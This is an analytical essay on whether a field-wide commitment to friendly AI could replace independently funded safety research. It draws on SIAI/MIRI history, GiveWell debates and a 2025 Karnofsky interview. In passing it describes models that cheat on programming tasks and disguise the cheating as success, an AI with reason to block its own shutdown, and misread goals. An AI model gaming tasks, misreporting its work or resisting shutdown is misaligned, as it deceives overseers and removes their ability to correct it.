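# Can a shared commitment to friendly AI among researchers and their funders replace separately funded safety work?

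## The proposal and what it would replace

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced artificial intelligence whose goals are good for people. Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000, a small charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined the term by conduct: AI systems able to make real-world plans would act to benefit people and not to harm them. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) later defined it by motives, as benevolent motivations that stay stable while a system improves itself.

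Most of the difficulty lies in keeping the machine's goals stable. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected that a machine about as good at AI research as people are would rewrite itself, perhaps a million times in a row, and they wanted its goals to survive every change. They worried that a machine with some other goal might, without malice, use up the energy and materials that keep people alive. In one example from the 2001 book, someone asks a system to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Nobody can tell by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. They hoped engineers might likewise be able to guarantee what an advanced AI is trying to do, even if they cannot guarantee the outcome,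 though in 2011 nobody knew how.

Since about 2011, people who take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously have disagreed over where to put their effort. Some favor independent safety funding, meaning money for safety work from people who do not build or buy the AI systems concerned. Others favor a shared commitment, meaning a norm or joint promise to avoid catastrophic outcomes, held by most of those who build or pay for AI. Supporters of the commitment hope it would make the separate funding unnecessary.

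### What donors could choose between in 2011

Independent safety funders had few groups to support. In a conversation published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who gave money to SIAI, said he knew of two to five safety-conscious research groups, depending on how one counted. SIAI was the one donors kept asking about.

They asked GiveWell, an American organisation that researches charities and recommends a few of them. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky first answered in a GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010). He thought the risks from AI were enormous and called it a shame that many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. In February 2011 he interviewed Jasen Murray and others from SIAI and wrote up the conversation, with their corrections.

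Murray and his colleagues described a mix of projects. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality and planned to attend a conference at Google on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's), where he hoped to meet people for a future Friendly AI team. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications. Murray ran a Fellows programme that brought visitors in for a few months, at that point to work on modelling friendliness. Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of muddled areas of research, such as diet. The central theoretical question was how a program could keep rewriting itself without ever changing its overall goal.

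All this cost about $500,000 a year, of which the Fellows programme and four full-time salaries made up roughly $400,000. The programme took about $15,000 a month, and the salaries ranged from $36,000 for Salamon to $80,000 for Yudkowsky. Independent safety funding was precarious in 2011. Over the previous year the institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000, and the investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, found a similar dependence in 2007, when three donors gave $323,000. The institute had also reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, and its assets would not have covered a year of spending.

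Karnofsky asked whether the institute could do substantially more with substantially more money. Murray's side answered that they had no immediate plans for the extra money, but that a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once the groundwork and the team existed. In a comment under the GiveWell post, Karnofsky noted that by January 2012 representatives had told him they did have a use for more money, but had not spelled it out.

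Karnofsky accepted that unfriendly AI could put humanity's existence at risk, and that building a friendly one first would do astronomical good. He held back mainly because he doubted the team and its approach. The people who seemed to him best placed to judge mostly ignored the institute's arguments or disagreed with them, and he saw few achievements of the kind that many attempt but few manage. He suggested that a group with real insight into AGI should be able to sell something harmless along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software. The institute's people disagreed, because general knowledge about how to build AGI could help somebody build the unfriendly kind first. Karnofsky also rejected the argument that a minute chance of success was enough given the stakes. He called this Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising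 an absurdly large and absurdly unlikely reward. The institute agreed with him on this point.

These objections apply to one charity and don't settle whether safety needs its own funding. His test also has a weakness, which he partly admitted in the interview. Experts may have no good rebuttal to an argument because they have never examined it. If the field took the risk seriously, donors would at least have better judges of such arguments.

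Participants in a rationality workshop that summer made a rival proposal to pay for good research papers on AI safety until a large share of AI researchers took the matter seriously. *Safety culture and the marginal effect of a dollar* presented the idea with a rough estimate that made it look extremely cost-effective. In his chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) had warned that such plans, which depend on winning over a majority, take years and enormous effort, and that history books focus on the few movements that succeed.

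In practice the two offers overlapped. Salamon and Shulman's academic publishing was a form of persuasion, and Murray added a comment to the interview notes that outreach on AI safety was also a significant goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues had written in 2010 that the institute was too small to do all the needed research and aimed to get it started elsewhere. Tallinn told Karnofsky that tools for making AI safe were clearly worth more than awareness of the problem, yet he ranked pointing out the problem as the institute's most important contribution by far. Donations to SIAI in 2011 funded both theory and outreach, and nobody could say how much went to each.

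A year later Karnofsky turned down both offers. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he imagined a programmer who releases a dangerous system to beat rivals to power. That programmer would ignore any theory of friendliness, since using it would slow the project down. Karnofsky concluded that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe systems, rather than more theory or awareness. His view of the institute later softened. Open Philanthropy, a funder he went on to direct, made a grant to MIRI, and Karnofsky (2016) looked back on his earlier scepticism of both the institute and the community that had introduced him to it.

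### Who would have to commit

The phrase "AI research community" suggests professors, and in 2011 universities had most of the people a safety campaign could reach with papers. One commenter on *Safety culture and the marginal effect of a dollar* pointed out that universities had far more clever people than SIAI would ever hire, and already had a network for paying them to study what interested them.

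Companies mattered at least as much. Tallinn thought Google was the only large internet firm actually working on AGI. He quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers really should listen to Yudkowsky. Dario Amodei, who joined the call with Karnofsky and Tallinn and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar firm might within a few years change everyone's idea of what intelligent systems are like. Tallinn looked to neuroscientists and start-ups instead, but Amodei's guess has proved more accurate. The people who need convincing in a company may also not be researchers. Another commenter on the workshop proposal argued that managers and directors decide what gets built, so a campaign aimed at engineers would reach the wrong people.

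Military research agencies belong on the list because they pay for much of the work. The best known, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), has funded American AI research since the 1960s, a good deal of it in universities. A researcher may sincerely promise to be cautious while the agency funding the laboratory wants faster progress.

Karnofsky thought the most likely early AGI was a system that only answers questions, and that its owner could use it to design superweapons before anybody else had one. If so, a single day's lead might be decisive, and armed forces would have the strongest interest in gaining it. Yudkowsky and colleagues worried that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win an arms race. They also thought a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce, because the benefits and the competitive advantage would tempt everyone.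 Defence ministries have since adopted AI policies, but in the 2011 exchanges military rivalry was mainly a reason to expect reckless developers to finish first. A commitment that binds every university but not their military funders would fail in such a race.

### Money, organisations and technical work

Separately funded safety work involves donors' money, separate organisations and the technical work itself, and a commitment might be able to replace some of these but not others.

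If Google's managers had adopted Tallinn's view in 2011 and covered SIAI's half a million dollars a year from the company's budget, donors could have spent their money on something else. The institute would still have existed and done the same research, but it would have depended on a developer (a company or laboratory that builds advanced AI systems) for its funding.

Private donors could still be needed even if separate AI safety organisations closed. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute worked on these risks without needing a free-standing charity. Yet a commenter writing on the institute's behalf in the discussion of *Safety culture and the marginal effect of a dollar* complained that it had too little private money, and so had to do work less relevant to the problems it cared about to get academic grants. If every computer science department in the world took up AI safety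 on similar terms, SIAI could close, but Thiel's donations would still be useful.

Technical work is the hardest of the three to replace. A researcher can care deeply about safety and still not know how to keep a self-modifying program's goals fixed. One critic of the workshop proposal made this the main objection, arguing that it is easy to be concerned about safety, and that the researcher who would otherwise have built the first AGI might not be good enough to build a friendly one. Persuasion might at most get such a person to give up.

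If everybody kept a promise not to build self-improving machines, nobody would need a theory of friendliness. Karnofsky's version was milder. He thought that AI could remain a tool that ranks possible actions and displays them, as Google Maps does with routes, while people decide what to do. A commitment to build only such tools would remove most of the need for the theory. Somebody would still have to check that no laboratory was cheating, ideally somebody who did not work for the laboratories. A promise of restraint might therefore end the need for the research but create a new need for independent organisations and money.

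Tallinn expected the commitment and the separate work to be what economists call complements, which raise each other's value, rather than substitutes, which make each other unnecessary. He argued that the institute's research made it more likely that safety-aware people would build the first powerful systems, and that those people would then want safety tools and techniques. If Tallinn was right, donors would have more reason to pay for such tools if the field cared more about safety.

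### Belief, norm, pledge and rule

How much safety work a commitment can replace also depends on the kind of commitment. For example, a laboratory might be about to switch on a program that can rewrite its own code and that no outsider has examined.

A researcher at an AI laboratory may privately believe that it is dangerous to switch on an advanced program without an outside examination, but that belief may change nothing if a rival is close or the director gives the order. A norm adds other people's disapproval. The researcher knows beforehand that colleagues will think badly of anyone who skips the examination and will perhaps refuse to work with them. This only has an effect when colleagues can find out and the offender cares what they think. A laboratory makes a public pledge when it announces that it will not switch on such a program without an outside examination. Critics can then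 quote the wording against it, but if no law compels the promise and no court enforces it, the pledge is voluntary and the laboratory can withdraw it by publishing another announcement. A binding rule gives a regulator or a judge the power to impose a penalty.

The stronger of these do not make the weaker ones unnecessary. *Safety culture for AI is important*, a later forum post, uses the example of car companies that cheated on emissions tests to argue that audits and regulations turn into box-ticking where people do not care about safety. Belief is also much weaker than a norm. One commenter in 2011, who stressed that SIAI did not endorse the workshop's model, expected much less than its drafters did from convincing 30% of AI researchers that the risk mattered, partly because AI design also depends on sanity and know-how, and partly because researchers are not the only actors.

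A shared commitment is a norm or joint promise, stronger than a private belief but weaker than a binding rule. A poll in which most AI researchers say they are worried is therefore weak evidence that a commitment exists. If a law with inspectors and fines keeps laboratories careful, their care is not due to the commitment alone.

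## The case that a shared commitment is enough

The argument for relying on a shared commitment is that a developer's engineers and managers, not an outside charity, choose how to design a system, how long to test it and when to switch it on. They do not want a catastrophe, which would kill them and their families along with everyone else, and their field has far more talent and money than any separate institute. On this view, anyone who wants safe AI should try to change what the field regards as normal practice, and the field will then do the safety work itself.

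A careful developer who makes a breakthrough still needs enough time to make the system safe before a careless rival catches up. In the discussion of *Safety culture and the marginal effect of a dollar*, the 2011 post that proposed paying for papers on AI safety, one commenter noted that the first five nuclear powers got the bomb in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Going by those dates, a leader might have a few years, though the commenter added that scientists often reach the same result at almost the same time.

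Some people there also defended the claim about motives. One doubted that people clever enough to build an AGI could miss its danger. Another argued that most engineering projects with lives at stake succeed, and that the Titanic and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge are exceptions, but admitted that cars and coal mines have killed far more people than engineering failures because society wants the benefits. The example of cars weakens the argument, because car companies sell cars even though nobody there wants road deaths. A developer could likewise dread a catastrophe and still accept a small chance of one.

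In one version of the argument, no campaign is needed. If a few cheap, simple measures are enough to make AI safe, any group sophisticated enough to build it would presumably adopt them once it saw real progress. The commenter who raised this point meant it as an objection to the proposal, since donors would be paying for something that would happen anyway. But if the measures are difficult, concern alone will not enable a group to carry them out.

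The field's size is the most persuasive part of the case. In 2011 SIAI's Friendly AI team consisted of two people, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 people elsewhere were doing relevant AI research and that a campaign got one in a hundred of them to work on friendliness. The team would gain fifty colleagues paid by universities. One commenter thought the main reason to persuade mainstream researchers was that some would start working on the problem, which mattered more than whether the rest thought twice before building an AGI. The argument therefore works even if persuasion fails with nearly everybody. But the other 4,950 would go on building more capable systems, and the argument does not ensure that the fifty would finish first.

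A campaign to change the field's norms might be the best use of the next dollar and still not be enough, because most of the danger could remain.

### What it would cost to persuade researchers

The workshop participants who drafted the 2011 estimate divided researchers by how hard they were to persuade. Blog posts had already convinced the easiest, and the hardest would take a committed friend years to persuade. Many in between would change their minds if they saw plenty of good safety papers, by many different people, in machine learning and computer science journals. The participants guessed that this middle group made up 30% of all researchers and that 100 papers would persuade them. They estimated that each paper would cost $100,000, roughly the cost of a graduate student for a year, including recruitment and management.

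To estimate how many lives would be saved by winning over researchers, they assumed that one researcher, picked at random from the whole field, would have the key insight behind the first AGI. Humanity would survive if that researcher took safety seriously and would otherwise die out. They put the current risk from AI at 10%. Winning over 30% of researchers would then remove 30% of that risk, or 3 percentage points, at a cost of 100 × $100,000, or $10 million. That is a reduction in risk of 3 in a billion for each dollar.

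About 7 billion people were alive at the time, so each dollar would save 21 lives on average, at about five cents a life. The post mistakenly gives "a little over two", about a tenth of the correct figure. The participant who wrote it up distrusted even the smaller figure, but thought the plan would remain an extraordinarily good deal unless somebody found a reason to divide the estimate by a further thousand or more. Dividing it by a thousand would leave one life saved for about $500. Starting from the correct figure, the estimate would have to be divided by about ten thousand to reach that level.

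Commenters found a good part of it. One, apparently posting as GuySrinivasan, estimated how likely the converts were to behave safely when it mattered. Perhaps 2% would have a 50% chance of success, another 10% would have a 10% chance, and the remaining 88% would have about a 1% chance. The average is just under 3%, a roughly thirtyfold discount. A defender of the original estimate conceded that 30% was plausible as the share who would come to believe in safety, but not as the share who would act on that belief.

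The same commenter cut the estimated benefit by another factor of ten because, when a careful researcher has the key insight, somebody else would usually have it soon after, leaving the careful researcher a lead of a couple of years or less. The commenter also allowed for the chance that friendly AI is impossible or far harder than ordinary AI, and arrived at about 9% of the original benefit, using numbers the commenter called crazy.

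Together, the two discounts divide the estimate of 21 lives per dollar by 300, which leaves about 0.07, or one life for $14. The commenter also thought the campaign might snowball, because the first 30% of converts would make the subject respectable and could draw in up to 80% of the field, but expected this to raise the estimate by a factor of 1.5 at most. Even after these corrections, the plan looks very cheap.

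It looks cheap largely because of the 10%, for which the post gave no argument. One critic asked why the figure should not be 0.000001%. At that figure, the original model, before any discount, estimates a cost of nearly half a million dollars per life saved, and the critic would rather have built wells in Africa. The other inputs are not much better supported. Dividing 30% evenly among 100 papers, for instance, assumes that the first paper persuades as many people as the hundredth, although a single journal paper might persuade nobody.

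The 10% matters less to a donor who already takes the risk seriously, because it scales the value of a persuasion campaign and of a friendliness institute equally. The choice between them depends on how much of the risk each removes per dollar, and the post estimated this only for persuasion. One commenter thought the model made persuasion look too effective, but added that many of the same assumptions would also overstate the odds of an SIAI team building a safe AI. Another reader asked whether anybody had done a similar analysis for worldwide safety regulation, or for building a friendly AI directly. Without such figures, $14 a life does not show that persuasion is a better use of money than separate research.

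The plan also needed $10 million from outside donors, because the field was not going to pay for 100 papers on a subject it ignored. The participant who wrote the post intended, once rich, to give SIAI money to pay other people to think and write about safety. A commitment reached this way might later replace independent safety funding, but only after donors had provided a great deal of it.

Much of the money would have gone to technical work as well. A sceptical reader wondered what an eleventh paper could add after ten had warned that AGI is dangerous. The respondent answered that papers could make the point indirectly, for example by analysing whether a particular way of giving a program goals is stable, or by designing fake network connections for testing a program safely. The respondent suspected that such papers might persuade better than direct warnings. A separate safety institute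 would also want to do this kind of research.

Two practical doubts went largely unanswered. Someone asked for a historical case in which funders had drawn an academic discipline's attention to a subject by commissioning papers on it. The example given in reply was the tobacco industry, which had paid the psychologist Hans Eysenck to study links between personality and cancer. Its aim was to muddy a question that scientists were already studying. SIAI's own experience of commissioning papers was also discouraging. Its 2010 appeal had listed several, and a commenter familiar with the results reported long delays, difficulty getting skilled people to make progress, and one outside author who never delivered.

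### Caution as ordinary engineering practice

In the emails that make up most of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky suggested that software developers already follow a rule that would keep advanced AI safe, so nobody needs to persuade them of it. They write programs that give people information, and they don't connect a program to anything that acts by itself unless they are very confident that doing so is safe.

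He sketched this reporting program, his counterpart to Google Maps, in a few lines of code. One function works out what the user wants, and another uses a fixed set of data to predict the results of each possible action. Only the prediction step has to exceed what people and computers could already do. Nothing in the code carries out an action, so he saw no reason for the program to seize computers or rewrite itself.

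Karnofsky (2012) extended the argument to how programmers judge their own work. They tested Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and they judged Apple's assistant Siri by whether it helped people. In practice, programmers call a program "intelligent" when it does what they consider good, so some friendliness may come with ordinary development. He had much less faith in a machine designed from theory and released without experiment. He thought the chance of disaster exceeded 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that such a machine was friendly. He wanted developers to give software more freedom one step at a time, dropping a human check only after experience showed that the step worked.

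His other reason for doubting early friendliness research was that better tools would overtake it. He compared it to designing Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed. He expected people working with specialised AI to become far better at thinking about AI long before anyone built an AGI, and thought a program superhuman only at philosophy might redo the institute's work very quickly. He thought knowledge that becomes useful only once society can build an AGI was almost certain to be out of date by then.

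Tallinn did not accept that a reporting program would remain one. Somebody could add a short "master" program that repeatedly asks it a question and acts on the answer. In his example, the master program asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends it. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop was probably easy. Tallinn also expected competition to push people into adding it. If several groups owned such systems, each would want to cut the time its system spent waiting for human decisions. He also thought programmers would use an early AGI to help write the next version, much as they use a compiler, which translates code for a machine, to compile its own successor. Karnofsky replied that they would do this in clearly safe ways, such as asking for suggestions and considering them.

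Tallinn had some evidence about whether developers were careful, though only from conversations. The developers of specialised AI he had spoken to were usually unaware of safety problems, and those who did know about them had often learned of them from SIAI. If that was typical, the caution Karnofsky relied on applied to familiar software faults and not to the danger at issue. The conversations also suggest that someone outside the field had to raise the subject before the field could commit to anything.

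Tallinn granted that later tools might make the institute's work obsolete, but said people should not assume this any more than they should assume an asteroid would hit the earth that afternoon. He gave at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades, which Karnofsky did not find unreasonable, and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure even if the moment is not ideal. In an earlier version of this argument, Tallinn had spoken of defusing a bomb, and Karnofsky had replied that none of them knew anything about bombs and that a bomb squad might be on its way.

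Tallinn finally tried to write down what Karnofsky had to believe. Barring some other disaster, there had to be an over 99% chance that the first AGI would be a reporting program, AND that it would have no harmful side effects, AND that nobody would use it to make another kind of AGI. Tallinn thought this claim was less than 10% likely to be true because it had "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1% likely given the other evidence. The arithmetic supports his doubt. If the three conditions are independent, each must be about 99.7% likely for all of them to hold with 99% probability. If each is 90% likely, all three hold only 73% of the time.

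Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position, though it captured his main intuitions. He thought specialised AI would most likely overtake SIAI's work before any AGI appeared. He also pointed out that any prediction can be rewritten as a long chain of conditions. In his view, it was the usefulness of SIAI's research that depended on a long chain. He concluded that they disagreed more about how to handle uncertainty and how people would use AI than about computers.

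Later developments in the field give some support to each of them. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 for the podcast of the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky described models that cheat on programming tasks and disguise the result as success. He also said it was clear that nobody knew how to make AI systems behave exactly as intended. Companies had released these systems and customers were giving them work without waiting for the degree of trust he had expected in 2011. Some of his current work concerns the situation Tallinn described, in which AI carries out AI research.

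His prediction about tools has held up better. He said in 2025 that almost nothing anyone did about AI risk a few years earlier had a direct effect, but that researchers now have real systems to study and can tell whether they have solved a problem. He also hopes that AI systems at roughly human level will do safety research, possibly completing millions of years of human work within a few months. An early theory of friendliness would add little to that. He cannot be sure that such systems will do the work honestly.

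### Safety work inside the companies

By 2025 Karnofsky worked at Anthropic, and the interview contains what may be the best current argument for leaving safety to developers. He said that some ways of reducing the risk are open only to a company competing at the frontier, because they require powerful models, many users or influence over rivals. Safety staff inside such a company can build a safety measure, find out what breaks and change the product without having to persuade people elsewhere in the field.

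He hopes these measures will spread because they are cheap. Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into breaking its rules. It took effort to make them work, and more effort to make them cheap and practical enough for other companies to adopt. He compared this with solar power, which heavy spending on research eventually made competitive on price. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has already spread through the industry, although people dispute whether it makes AI safer or only more useful.

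He also expects companies to compete on responsibility. If talented people prefer a careful employer, its rivals have to become more careful too if they want to recruit them. He said that many of Anthropic's best people are there because they want the company to work on safety, so that work partly pays for itself. A company can also publish what it learns from watching its own models in use, which helps outsiders whatever its competitors do.

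If this is right, the field does not need to share the commitment. A company that does not care about catastrophe may still adopt a filter that costs little and protects its reputation. The mechanism stops working when a precaution is expensive, for example when it means delaying a model for a year while a rival releases one. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, raised a similar worry that growing competition might leave Anthropic nothing to spend on safety. Karnofsky called this a very strong possibility and did not know whether Anthropic would still be at the frontier in a few years.

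Karnofsky also argues that not every developer has to be careful. In the 2011 model, one researcher drawn at random decided the fate of the world, so each unconvinced researcher added to the chance of extinction. Karnofsky expects many AI systems to exist at once. If careful companies hold 90% of the resources, their systems can help detect and stop the dangerous ones, as police usually contain criminals who follow fewer rules. He put the odds of a good outcome at roughly even, although he rated humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten. Wiblin objected that the most reckless company might have the best model, and that a terrorist seeking a biological weapon needs only one system that will help. Karnofsky accepted that biological weapons are an unusually hard case for defenders, and that a reckless company in the lead would be a real problem.

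Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, who co-founded the company, and Wiblin estimated the family's stake at tens and conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. For that reason, Karnofsky told listeners to judge his arguments rather than trust him. The claim that a company can do research on its own models that outsiders cannot is easy to accept whoever makes it, but his favourable view of how well Anthropic balances safety against winning needs support from people with no stake in the answer.

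Karnofsky also did not say that the work inside companies was enough. He thought other organisations were doing "amazing work", and that non-profits had a neutrality he could no longer offer. Outsiders also play a large part in his examples. He recalled that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had paid campaigners to press food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. The companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap, and he thought they had kept perhaps half of the promises or more. Safety frameworks, the published policies that state which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions, have a similar origin. Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023 with the researcher Paul Christiano and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and most large developers then adopted some version of it.

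He denied that the big developers share the wish to avoid catastrophe in the way the argument requires. He said that many of them do not believe in the risk, and that some may accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. He expected progress to slow only slightly if everybody who shares his fears left the AI companies. He also thought it unwise to rely on any company's promises, and saw no way to make the risk really low unless governments made every developer follow the same rules.

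## The case that safety needs its own people and money

A developer may sincerely want a safe system and not know how to build one. Yudkowsky raised this objection in a 2011 comment, which a reply in the thread identifies as his. He was responding to the model in *Safety culture and the marginal effect of a dollar*, in which humanity survives as long as the researcher with the key insight takes safety seriously. If that were enough, he wrote, he would put practically all his effort into publicity and academia and stop trying to assemble a Friendly AI team.

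Yudkowsky thought friendly AI might need completely different technologies from the first AGI. Ad-hoc methods of self-improvement could make a program powerful enough to end the world without giving it stable goals. A researcher worried about this would have to drop an idea they loved and start again on a harder problem, or leave the field. He expected few people to do either.

If the researcher did leave, somebody else would soon reach the same point. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards until the fatal one turns up. Persuasion therefore gains some time, though he thought not much, and that time helps only if somebody uses it to work out how to build a friendly system.

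How long a shared commitment delays AGI depends heavily on how many researchers it reaches. Suppose researchers picked at random reach the breakthrough one after another, two years apart, and every convinced one stops. If 30% of the field is convinced, an average of 0.43 researchers stop before an unconvinced one arrives, delaying the first AGI by about ten months. If 90% is convinced, nine researchers stop on average and the delay is 18 years. At 99% it is almost two centuries. The two-year gap is invented, and it would probably shrink as the knowledge spread, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky's objection is very strong against a campaign to win over a third of the field, but much weaker against a commitment that nearly everybody keeps.

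The participant who had written up the model replied that academics could do much of the missing research if they thought it worthwhile. The participant added that a safety-conscious researcher who made a breakthrough was supposed to hand the whole project to experts on friendliness. The participant acknowledged that those experts would have to exist already, though a lack of money did not seem to be the obstacle. So even the persuasion plan relied on a separate group of specialists.

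Researchers could also change direction instead of carrying on or quitting. *Publish AI Research Guidelines*, a forum proposal, suggested that it might be much easier to persuade them to do this than to quit, and that the institute could publish recommendations on which lines of work would help friendliness. The proposal acknowledged that somebody would have to understand every major area of AI research well enough to judge it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* later counted such shifts as a way of slowing dangerous AI, along with an agreement among researchers to halt certain kinds of system until they are confident of their safety. Both proposals answer part of Yudkowsky's objection, but they also need people who can tell a dangerous line of research from a safe one.

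### Careful projects are slower

Another commenter, apparently Carl Shulman, saw room for much more academic work on AI risk but worried that commercial or military competition could force projects to trade a good deal of safety for speed. A reckless or self-deceiving project would then be more likely to finish first, whereas the model assumed that every researcher had the same chance.

If 30% of projects are careful and the model gives every project an equal chance, a careful one finishes first 30% of the time. If each careful project has only half the chance of a careless one, the figure falls to about 18%, so the campaign would lose about two-fifths of its effect even though it had persuaded just as many people.

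He also called it fairly heroic to assume, as the model did, that safety-conscious researchers always succeed in making their AI safe. He thought nobody should put a high probability on precautions being enough if they take few resources. Precautions that take a lot of resources widen the speed gap, because the projects that adopt them fall further behind.

Both points also count against a separate team, because it would be careful and tiny. When asked what would make the institute's own team different, the same commenter claimed no special advantage for it and listed some things that might make any project safer. One was an organisation that could slow down, or even go back, if it discovered a powerful but risky design, instead of pressing ahead out of inertia. Another was a long lead over rivals. A charity with no customers may find it easier to stop than a company does, but it is unlikely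 to gain a long lead.

### Five people in a room

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, executive director of what was by then MIRI, met three critics: Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he kept agreeing with the other two that MIRI's strategy was bad. The following January, MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript, edited and partly paraphrased.

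Yudkowsky argued for a separate effort. Civilisation did not seem to be handling friendliness on its own, and he didn't expect that to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of making some AGI project's machine safe by bringing it a set of results thirty years later. He thought the project that succeeded would have to build for safety from the start, with far more concern than he saw in any existing project, though it did not have to be MIRI's.

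Muehlhauser mostly supported him. Engineers design autopilot software differently from ordinary software because they need guarantees about its behaviour, while the quickest route to AGI was probably a collection of machine-learning tricks not designed to provide such guarantees. His own reasons were more mixed. He thought that nobody else would start on the technical problems, that some strategic insights come only from trying to build the thing, and that academics responded better to technical work than to strategy papers.

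Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be there from the beginning. He argued that the more safety research exists, the later in development a team can apply it. Building for safety from the ground up takes the least research but by far the most outreach, because you have to persuade the builders before they begin. On this account, research can replace some of the persuasion. For instance, a company that never thought about friendliness while designing a model could still use a filter that works on the finished model.

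Amodei thought that a safe system and a working system might largely be the same thing. If badly designed AI tends to misunderstand the world, most dangerous designs would fail before they could do much harm. Yudkowsky replied that a safe system has to work, but a working system does not have to be safe. He gave the example of an AI that has made people happy thousands of times while its makers watched, but whose real goal is smiles. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it fills the world with them. Its makers misunderstood its goal, but the AI made no mistake about the world. An AI can correct its false beliefs when its predictions fail, but there is no similar way for it to correct its goal.

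Steinhardt and Amodei thought this machine was too badly built to be plausible, and Steinhardt expected that anything so brittle would have broken down long before. Later events partly support each side. The cheating models that Karnofsky described in 2025 did not do what their makers intended, but they worked well enough to sell. However, people noticed the cheating while the models were still weak enough to study, as Steinhardt might have hoped.

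Steinhardt and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about incentives. Steinhardt said that people had plenty of reason to get an AI's goals right well before it surpassed humans. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky predicted that would still be true in thirty years. Steinhardt then recalled programs that watch an expert drive and work out which goals would explain the driving. Yudkowsky granted that companies would develop tools of this sort but expected them to stay well below human levels of abstraction. Taken narrowly, his thirty-year prediction has already proved wrong, because AI companies now routinely train models on people's judgements and employ safety staff. People still dispute whether that work addresses the problem he had in mind.

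Yudkowsky misjudged the technology but was largely right about how people would treat systems they couldn't understand. He described AI research as a search for whatever performs well, followed by some effort to understand it. If a system's inner workings proved hard to read, he expected researchers to give up and use it anyway. He also thought neural networks had lost out to more intelligible methods, but Steinhardt told him that nothing in the field was hotter. Companies went on to build their most capable systems from neural networks that they still can't fully interpret.

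### Could academics do it?

Karnofsky wanted friendliness to become an academic field like string theory, because he thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself. Yudkowsky could not imagine how everybody would learn to build a friendly AI unless somebody had learned to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier. He estimated that only 10% of the work was specific to friendliness and that the rest was building AI to an unusually rigorous standard, so publishing the whole solution would mean publishing most of a recipe for AGI. Muehlhauser thought the real disagreement might be over how much of the problem academics could safely tackle in public, since MIRI was already trying to interest them.

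The 10% was a guess about a kind of machine that nobody has built, and it fits some later safety work better than the rest. Training on human judgements also made models more useful, but a published filter against dangerous requests gives a rival very little help in building a stronger model. A commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* later gave their impression that every researcher they knew outside a small core at MIRI thought AI built with mainstream methods could be made safe, even if doing so was very hard. If that is right, the technical case for working apart from the field is weaker than Yudkowsky believed, though the safety work still needs doing.

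Yudkowsky also doubted the academics' ability. He said people invented schemes for friendly AI but never tried to break them, as anyone in computer security would with a new code. Karnofsky thought this only showed that they had not taken the subject seriously. He said that in other neglected fields, casual visitors talk nonsense until the field gains standing and the thinking improves. Amodei pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument was circular, because all his evidence of a rare skill came from the subject whose importance was in question. Yudkowsky replied that he would believe in other people's progress when he saw it. This is a reasonable rule for choosing whom to hire, but it can't show what academics would achieve with money and encouragement.

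Yudkowsky then asked the group how to design an AI that does not resist its own shutdown. An AI whose goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible has a reason to block its off switch, because the stack will be lower if somebody switches it off. Steinhardt first proposed a computer that halts whenever a certain input changes to one. Yudkowsky objected that this described the hardware, and that a clever program would build itself new hardware without the feature. After more attempts, Steinhardt decided that the problem had an easy version, which neither of them found very interesting, and a hard one that depended on several other unsolved problems.

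Amodei had suggested that MIRI explain in plain English why such problems matter and trust clever people to do the rest. Yudkowsky thought he had to do perhaps half of the research before anybody else could join in. The exchange about the button gives both some support. A capable computer scientist needed a long argument just to understand the question, and MIRI was one of the few places where anyone was writing such questions down. But once he understood the question, he could say which parts to work on first.

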